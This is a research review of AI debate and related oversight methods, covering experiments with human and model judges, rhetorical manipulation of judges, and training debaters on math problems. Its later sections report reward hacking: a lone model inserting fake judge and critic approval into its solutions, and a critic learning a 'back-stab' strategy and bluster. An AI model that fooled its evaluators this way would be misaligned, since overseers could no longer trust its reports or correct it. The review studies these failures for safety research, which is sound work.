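*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes the main alternative to competition. Two AI systems, called consultants, first answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists the points of conflict and states who has the better argument on each. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports low, medium or high confidence. This continues until they agree, for at most five turns. The judge then sees both final positions and decides.

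The aim is to reduce a broad disagreement to its crux, a disputed premise or step that a weak judge can check. One question asks for an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, but the only route it gave to 24 was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. The crux is whether the solution uses all four numbers, which even a weak judge can check by counting. In an ordinary debate on this question, GPT-4o had to defend 6 for five rounds, although its opponent had pointed out the mistake.

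Jiang and colleagues used 620 cases from three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam). In every case, exactly one consultant started with the right answer. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the consultants. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the question sets and judges.

| Consultants | Judge alone | Stronger consultant alone | Separate arguments from both | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
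|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Average | 19.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, question set and judge. The largest gain was 27.5 points, with Gemma-3-4B as judge. Choosing at random between the consultants' answers would score 50%, so on average debate did not help these judges beyond giving them two answers to choose from.

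Always accepting the stronger consultant's first answer would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution. A judge may not know which consultant is stronger, so the researchers also ran a balanced test in which each was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution won 11 of the 12 comparisons, with an unweighted average of about 59% against 42% for debate. But with GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, it scored only about 35%, and the consultants usually converged on the wrong answer.

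### How little the judge decided

The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. If the judge accepts whatever they agree on, its accuracy is roughly

P(both right) + P(still disagree) × q,

where q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly when the consultants still disagree. If they disagree 4% of the time, replacing a judge who guesses with a perfect one adds only two percentage points.

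GPT-4o-mini accepted the shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The reported accuracies imply that more than 200 of those answers were wrong. The method worked mainly because the consultants corrected each other, and the judge rarely acted as a check on them.

This also explains why the benefit depends on the judge's strength. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points for stronger ones. A stronger judge can learn from a debate, but under disagreement resolution it has little left to decide once the consultants agree.

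The consultants' stated confidence would not have helped the judge much either. Jiang and colleagues scored it by its squared distance from the outcome, counting "high" as 0.75, so lower scores are better. A consultant that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when it was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it almost always reported high confidence, whether or not it was right.

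### What cooperation gives up

Defenders of debate reply that when two systems cooperate for a shared reward, neither has an incentive to expose an error that both would rather leave alone. Debate is zero-sum, so one side always gains by revealing a flaw that the judge can recognize.

In an invented example, a small change in scoring is enough to make a critic stay silent about a flaw. A critic that keeps quiet wins 50% of the time. If it explains the flaw, it wins 48% of the time and loses 36%, and in the other 16% the judge is too confused to decide. If an undecided debate counts as half a win for each side, explaining the flaw gives the critic an average score of 56%, so it speaks up. If the designers penalize confusion by giving both sides nothing, that average falls to 48% and the critic stays silent.

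A critic that goes along with the proposer can also leave a false answer in place permanently. Lechner and colleagues construct a case with two possible arguments. The judge reaches the right verdict on the first argument whatever the critic says, but follows the critic on the second. The proposer starts with a random answer and argument, and changes them only when it loses. If the critic always agrees, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the proposer starts with a false answer and the second argument, in which case it keeps winning and never changes them. If the critic always objects, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

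Lechner and colleagues nevertheless see promise in cooperation, because cooperating debaters could raise the same objections in good faith. But they assume that both debaters aim to make few mistakes, and a developer would have to train that aim into them. Rewarding the debaters for agreeing would also reward any errors they share, and the developer could not reward correct answers without already knowing them.

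Some of this danger appears even when the models aren't trying to mislead. When Chen and colleagues had models seek consensus, strong models gave up correct judgments to agree with weaker ones. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o switched to the other consultant's answer in 86% of its moves, and about two fifths of those switches were from a right answer to a wrong one. A dishonest consultant that never changed its answer would probably do well against such a partner.

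Some direct evidence also supports rivalry, though it is thin. Kenton and colleagues report, with few details, that preliminary versions of their game that allowed draws, or in which the critic didn't train, did no better than a version with no critic.

Jiang and colleagues did not test models with aims of their own. They trained no models, and they assume that consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. The closest they came to testing such models was to tell one consultant to seek agreement, or to choose its most persuasive message from several. Neither change moved accuracy on GPQA by more than about four points, but a model told to be agreeable is a poor substitute for one that has a reason to conceal something. They also consider debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, which defenders of debate dispute.

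Sceptics have shown that contests can fail when the judge is weak, and defenders have a reason to distrust the untested alternative. The two sides disagree on four questions: whether judges can use what rivals tell them, how training changes the exchange, whether rivals make the same mistakes, and whether a contest can settle into an equilibrium that misleads the judge.

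## Do judges decide better after hearing both sides?

The easiest of these questions to test is whether judges can use what rival debaters tell them. Researchers show debates to judges and count the correct verdicts. In the experiments described here, nobody trained the debaters on those verdicts, so they hadn't learned any particular judge's weaknesses. Success in such a test means that debate can inform a judge, though it might stop doing so once debaters are trained on the verdicts.

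### Debates about a text the judge can't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked people to judge debates about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The judges were right more often after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer and the judge could question them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found the same when language models argued about science-fiction stories, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. In that study, human judges did better than model judges in every format.

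When the judge can't read the source text, debaters can help by quoting the passage that answers the question. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, and Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the early gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. The judges also had no prior opinions, and Michael and colleagues point out that they didn't test debate on judges with strong prior views.

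*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and multimodal reasoning, which combines text with images. On these tasks the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, and their only advantage was being stronger models. Debate still beat consultancy, but it gave little benefit over a judge model answering alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

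### What debate has to beat

Consultancy is a weak baseline in most of these experiments because the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) qualifies the finding that debate does better by noting this condition. A judge who always trusts such a consultant is right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead argued for its own answer, and that answer was right 75% of the time, the same judge would be right 75% of the time.

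*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions and could chat with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a short model-written argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. Both groups would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answers.

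A person who always defers to a model catches none of its errors, but deferring can look like oversight in an experiment. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models working alone. On the factual questions, people were more often right when they had talked to the model less. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which would beat either one alone even if nobody checked the model's answers.

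In the main experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language, and then researched them online. They became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Half of the freelancers also got research suggestions from the same model, which made no overall difference. The experiments included no debate longer than one turn, so they are better evidence about how people defer to AI than about debate.

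### People who changed their minds

The best recent evidence in debate's favor comes from people judging questions outside their expertise. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false one is that the country funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

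Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Started wrong and switched | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
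| Started right and switched | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The debate group's initial accuracy was unusually low, given that random guessing would be right about half the time. Random changes of mind would therefore have improved it somewhat, but they wouldn't explain why people who started wrong switched three times as often as people who started right. A consultant moved people toward and away from the right answer about equally, and left them more confident than a debate did.

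The final scores are weaker evidence than the switches. With groups of this size, a gap as large as that between 57.6% and 48.8% would arise by chance roughly one time in four. Although debate helped, people who had read a full case for each side still chose wrongly more than 40% of the time.

Carro and colleagues also asked 89 other people about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they took as a sign that the benefit carries over. However, the 95% confidence interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, so the result could still reflect guessing.

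People who judged debates were more often right when they were more confident. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as training signals, but would have to discard many others. Raising the threshold to 85 left 27.6% of the verdicts and hardly improved accuracy.

### Model judges that already knew the answer

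Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. Most of the models could answer the questions well before reading anything.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

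Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, started out fairly accurate and fell to chance. The other two small open models also lost accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much under consultancy (from 84.4% to 76.6%) as under debate, so it probably had trouble with one-sided or false arguments in general.

These models had little to learn from a debate, so the researchers also tried to give them mistaken beliefs that a debate could correct. A prompt told each judge to hold a general view of the topic, true in half of the cases and false in the other half, and to revise it only for good reasons. This lowered accuracy before the debate to about 50%. The debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, while the accuracy of the other three large models hardly changed.

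Even the best of these judges rarely recovered from a false view. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Among people who began with the false general view, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because a model that sticks to an assigned view may be following its instructions, while the people actually held their mistaken beliefs.

### Asking several judges

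If single judges often err, a developer might ask several and take the majority answer. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had seen the same debate. The groups' majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

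The vote itself contributed only a small part of this gain. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p),

which is about 63% here. So voting added around four points, as one would expect from three people who err independently, and the rest came from the debate.

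Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people who chatted for up to ten minutes after the debate were right 63.0% of the time before the chat and 62.2% after it. When people talked with two language models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Discussion could make model judges less accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and when consensus wasn't required, those with the right answer switched more often (25.8%) than those with the wrong one (17.7%). The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion in panels of seven different models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies. The mixed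 panels also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the models alone.

The experiment provides less evidence about systematic errors by judges, the kind that matters most for debate. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. They propose juries as a remedy, but warn that a jury whose members share a bias will preserve it.

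An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose each juror is right 70% of the time on 90% of claims, but only 30% of the time on the other 10%, because of a common misconception. A single juror is right 66% of the time overall. A jury of 101 whose errors are otherwise independent is right about almost every claim in the first group and wrong about almost every claim in the second, so it is right about 90% of the time overall.

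The larger jury does much better on a random test, but in a recursive debate the debaters choose which sub-claim reaches the judge. A dishonest debater who can steer the debate toward the misconception wins 70% of the time against one juror and nearly always against the jury. Voudouris and colleagues therefore want juries that stay accurate on the worst claims a debater can reach. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the researchers fixed in advance the statements that debaters argued for, so it measured only average performance.

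### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

A dishonest debater can exploit people's biases. To test this, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues used four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: relying on facts the judge had heard first (anchoring), adding logical fallacies, using technical jargon, or making the arguments longer. Each of the 369 participants judged one of the 68 dialogues.

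People chose the side that spoke first 67% of the time when that side used the trick, and 50% of the time when its opponent did. Moving the trick from one side to the other therefore changed about one verdict in six. The reported 8.6-point shift is half the difference between the two rates.

The researchers kept a rewritten dialogue only if it moved the verdict of at least one of six language models toward the manipulated side and moved none away from it. Otherwise they generated a new one. This is a reasonable imitation of a debater that searches for tricks that work, but it means that 8.6 points isn't the effect of an average piece of jargon or padding. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect alone. Their estimated effects ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, each with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

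A larger limitation is that the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's turns, so the opponent was still answering the original argument and never had the chance to point out the fallacy or translate the jargon. Debate's defenders expect such replies to protect judges. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these tricks within a debate, but not how they would respond if the opponent exposed the tricks.

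Judges did little better than chance overall. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a strong effect of speaking order, but their design can't isolate it well. The same side always opened in each story, so comparing the two orders also means comparing two stories with two others. Still, the first speaker won about 60% of the verdicts in both pairs of stories. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both sides argue at the same time and presenting the arguments in both orders.

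Only 30% of participants could identify the manipulative side afterwards. Those who could had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants answered the question about manipulation after giving their verdict, and those who had just rejected a side may have been quicker to call it manipulative, so the difference doesn't show that training people to spot tricks would protect them.

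Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence, rather than motive or opportunity, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. As a simpler aid, Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide. Nobody knows yet whether focusing on physical evidence makes people more careful or whether careful people are just more likely to do it.

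### A critic that knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues compared pairs of models that benefited from a critic with pairs that didn't, and worked out when debate helps a model judge. Their judges could see both the problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden text to quote. The critic could help only if it classified answers better than the judge did from the answer alone, and only if the judge used the critique.

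Debate doesn't necessarily help just because models are better at checking answers than at producing them. Models were better at checking in every pair tested, including the pairs in which debate made no difference.

Their measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and on incorrect answers. If 60.8% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8 out of 100. The next table gives the scores for the original experiments and for the mathematics problems that *When does debate help a weak judge* added. The first model in each pair argues and the second judges.

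| Task and models | Answer alone | Answer and its defense | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
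| Math: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Math: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Math: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first critique. On the pairs that benefited in the original experiments, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rounds in 94 to 99% of cases. A developer who only wants one verdict per answer could therefore ask for a single critique instead of a full debate. The later rounds may matter more for training, which these experiments didn't cover.

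The measured benefit of debate again depends on the comparison. Elasky and colleagues mainly compare full debate with consultancy, the second column. On the mathematics problems, every judge did worse after reading the proposer's defense than with the answer alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher with full debate than with consultancy, but this only brought it back to its score with the answer alone. Compared with the answer alone, one critique raises scores by 7 to 19 points in four of the eight rows and changes them by no more than two or three points in the other four.

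A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favors debate, because judges in a consultancy tend to agree with the only speaker. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures, which also showed a gain from debate over consultancy, though its size depended heavily on the measure. For the larger Qwen pair, accuracy was about 11 points higher with debate on the puzzles and 8 points higher on the code problems, but only 2.5 points higher on the mathematics problems, where macro-F1 had risen by 15.5.

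Where critics helped, they did so mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. In the original experiments, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and didn't reject many more correct ones. On the code problems, a second consultant arguing for the proposer's side didn't produce the same gain, so the benefit of the critique didn't come only from giving judges more text.

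Critics were useful partly because judges tend to accept the proposer's framing of a problem. One kind of puzzle shows a few example grids of colored squares before and after a change, and asks for the result of applying the same rule to a new grid. Judges' mistakes on these puzzles came mostly from adopting the proposer's idea of the rule. A critic could propose a different rule or show that the proposer's rule gave the wrong result on one of the example grids. On code problems, judges more often took shortcuts.

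But judges can adopt the critic's view just as readily. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. In the later post, Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges are mostly "rubber stamping". On one set of problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall (a measure of how many cases it classified correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the problems, since a critic tends to be wrong about hard ones.

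This is hard to reconcile with the finding that judges in successful pairs check what the critic says. The researchers found signs of checking in at least 78% of those judges' responses, but they looked only at responses that reached the right verdict. A judge can appear to check an argument and still accept its conclusion, right or wrong. If that is happening here, a critic that knows more than the judge will help as long as it is honest, but the judge will offer little protection against a dishonest one.

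### When the debaters pull further ahead

Debate is supposed to work for AI systems far more capable than their judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied four games to see how the success of oversight depends on this gap in capability. They rated each model's general ability with a system like the one used for chess players. Debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but the rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

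Engels and colleagues ran debates about TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The debaters' success stayed flat as they became more able, while the judge's success rose with the judge's own ability. The researchers find this promising because it suggests that an overseer can keep up with extremely persuasive debaters. But the results could have a less hopeful explanation, since a more able judge is more likely to know the answers without help, and two equally persuasive debaters may cancel each other out. The researchers also assume that both sides argue faithfully for their assigned positions.

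Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' results suggest that debate helps in a middle range, where the debaters know more than the judge but the judge can still follow them. The small open models in Carro and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, and so does Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5. The human participants don't fit, because they improved even though they were presumably further behind the debaters than any model was.

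### Why the experiments disagree

The results conflict much less if debate helps mainly by giving judges facts and objections they lack. When the debaters can read a text that is hidden from the judge, they are certain to have such facts. Carro and colleagues' human judges had no text hidden from them, but most people know little about supersonic aviation policy, so the effect was similar. The large language models had probably seen the same facts in training. Elasky and colleagues' critics helped when they noticed errors that the judge had missed.

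Giving the judge a fact isn't enough if the judge can't tell it from a made-up one. Gemma read the same debates as the human participants and judged less accurately as a result. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that language models handle debates poorly because developers have trained them mostly to answer questions directly. In that case, newer models or models with some practice as judges might do better, and the small models' drop in accuracy would be weak evidence about debate itself.

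Judges with strong prior beliefs may not change their minds when they get new information. Carro and colleagues chose obscure topics on which people hold weak opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used COVID-19 and climate change, on which opinions are stronger. Debate beat consultancy there too, but the human judges' accuracy improved less than in Carro and colleagues' study. Carro's judges started from a lower accuracy and had more room to improve, so stubbornness alone can't explain the difference. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, model judges with assigned human personas outperformed the real people, contrary to what someone who prefers human judges would expect.

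Debate can give people useful facts and still let rhetoric sway them, and the two effects are of comparable size. The gain from reading both sides was 16 points, while the shift from one side's manipulation was 8.6 points. For oversight, it matters whether the gain shrinks or the shift grows as debaters become more skilled.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would give every kind of judge the same questions and compare debate with three simpler alternatives: the answer alone, a single critique, and two arguments written separately. The comparison with separate arguments matters because Jiang and colleagues' judges did better with them than with a debate. Adding a consultant that chooses its own answer would show whether judges do better with debate than by deferring to the consultant.

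The experimenters would also need to vary what the judge knows, which they can't do cleanly with facts that may have been in a model's training data. *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a post on a small experiment, describes one solution. Its author wrote page-length descriptions of fictional subjects and controlled how much the judge knew about them. Researchers could use this method to vary how much of the text the judge sees, gradually going from none to all, and find where debate stops helping.

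A test of whether debate resists manipulation must let the opponent reply to the manipulative argument. Liu and colleagues' dialogues would need only one more step, in which the other side reads the rewritten argument and answers it. If verdicts still shifted by the same amount toward the side with the rewritten argument, the case for debate with human judges would be much weaker. If the shift disappeared, the original result would be better evidence about unanswered rhetoric than about debate.

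The accuracy of judges' verdicts may not be the right measure. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring how much better an AI system scores under a given method when it tells the truth than when it deceives. Two methods can produce equally accurate verdicts but reward honesty to different degrees, and a system in training would respond to the reward.

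Nearly all of these experiments used free-form debate, in which each side argues as it likes. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine its limits in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. The theorems concern debates with precise rules, so these structured protocols should be tested too. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls for trials of prover–estimator debate with human participants and for new tests of cross-examination. It also includes the question of how much small changes in people's judgments would alter the outcome of such protocols, since the guarantees depend on stability under such changes.

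Such a study would have to be much larger than existing ones. If the true accuracies are 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, researchers need about 500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Carro and colleagues had fewer than 100. Finding suitable questions may be harder than finding the people. The researchers must know the right answers, the judges must be unable to work them out, and the debaters must be free to look for the claims people most reliably get wrong.

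## What happens when both sides are trained to win

A judge that copes well with ordinary debates may still fail once debaters train on its verdicts. Training makes winning arguments more common, including those that win only because of a weakness in the judge.

Suppose a trick appears in 1 of every 1,000 arguments and wins 90% of the time, while other arguments win 50% of the time. A person who reads 200 arguments has an 82% chance of never seeing the trick. But if each round of training makes arguments more common in proportion to how often they win, the trick will appear in more than half of all arguments after 12 rounds.

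Lechner and colleagues want research on scalable oversight to centre on learning, but only a few groups have trained debaters. Training also changes what counts as success. Experiments with untrained debaters measure whether the judge reaches better verdicts, but a developer who trains a model through debate mainly wants the model to give better answers, which can happen even if the verdicts get worse.

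### Training on hidden texts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) showed the first clear gain from training. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier debates.

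During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. The final debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before this training, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters that did best with the training judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that they had partly learned the training judge's quirks.

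Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals mattered. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's. One-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate training leads a model to choose better ones.

### A critic that attacks every solution

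In 2026, two groups used competition mathematics to test what happens when both sides are trained to win. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their experiment in August. They contrast it with concurrent work by Wells, Velja and colleagues, in which the judge did much worse.

Wells and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as both proposer and critic, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer version of their game, the proposer gave a solution, the critic objected, the proposer replied, and the critic responded again. For comparison, they also trained one proposer with no critic and another on the true answers.

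The proposals improved. On problems outside the training set, they were more accurate after debate training than after training without a critic, though less accurate than after training on the true answers. The researchers had predicted this order.

In the longer game, the judge's agreement with the true answers fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or unproven, in harsh and emotive language, whether or not it contained a mistake. It often agreed with the proposer in its first message and then attacked the solution in its last one, when the proposer could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues named this the "back-stab" strategy.

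They also tried the debaters' own starting model as the judge. It could already classify solutions almost perfectly, so the training methods produced similar proposals. Even this judge came to reject more of the correct solutions, though more slowly.

These results come from a single run of each version, and the researchers had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline. The critic's behavior is probably a more reliable finding than the accuracy gain, since it appeared with both judges and follows from the rules. The critic earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution, and it faced no penalty for false objections.

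### The DeepMind protocol

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker at math than the model it was judging.

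Each debate had four steps:

1. The proposer reasoned in private and then wrote a solution.
2. The critic read the solution, reasoned in private and wrote a critique. The word limit was 50, 100 or 150, depending on the run.
3. The judge read everything except the private reasoning and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. If r was the share of votes for the proposer, the proposer earned r and the critic earned 1 − r. A critic that went over the word limit lost reward in proportion to the excess.

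The proposer and the critic shared one set of weights but received different prompts. About half of each training batch trained the proposer role, and the rest trained the critic role. Separate weights would have doubled the memory required, but with shared weights, learning in one role can interfere with learning in the other.

The researchers used the true answers to measure progress, but not as a reward in debate training. They trained one comparison model on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that, after training, developers would keep only the proposer's first solution. The critic exists to make the training signal more accurate.

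### A small gain at the peak

The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on held-out problems.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of what the judge's errors had cost. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

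The percentage sounds more impressive than the two-point gain behind it, and it is uncertain because the estimated ceiling of 77.30 comes from a single run, with a 95% interval that extends down to 75.85. Debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap if the true ceiling were 75.85, and about 34% if it were equally far above the estimate, at 78.75.

The evidence that debate's peak was higher at all is stronger, and comes from comparing four debate runs with three runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate did better, but they note that this figure overstates the certainty because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

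More importantly, accuracy without a critic began to fall soon after its peak, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Accuracy peaked later with a critic and then stayed close to that level. The researchers used the true answers to locate each peak. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training, and could easily end up with a model well below 72.6% accuracy.

### How the lone model fooled its judge

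The model without a critic learned to write remarks as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one example problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order over the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The model assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so it only counted which of the first seven letters might remain, and got 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all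 the cases gives 704. The model's solution also described an imaginary Bob (the researchers' name for the critic) who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the solution.

A trick like this works on almost any problem. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new problems stayed much smaller when the judge supplied the reward than when it was based on the true answers. They suspect that the judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few problems where it succeeds and then use it everywhere.

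Two simpler remedies made matters worse. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster. When the model had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster.

In the debate runs, the proposer did not resort to these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge also stayed reliable for much longer, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient. This is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, and it falls if the judge accepts more wrong answers or rejects more correct ones. The researchers also matched each version of one player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The proposer improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for the first 25%, with no clear sign of the cycling that can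 be a problem in generator–discriminator training.

### What the critic learned

Some critiques worked as debate's defenders hope. In one problem, the proposer claimed to have found the smallest possible value of an expression. The critic replied, within 100 words, that this value was impossible because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge correctly ruled against the proposer.

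Kenton and colleagues describe critics that relied on bluster, using bold type and capitals and insisting that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Early in training, the critics often conceded that a solution was right, but later they rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions.

Rewards also overrode the proposer's prompt. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the mistake, training brought its peak accuracy back to about the usual level. This test is mild because a model can abandon an instruction in its prompt more easily than an aim it has already learned.

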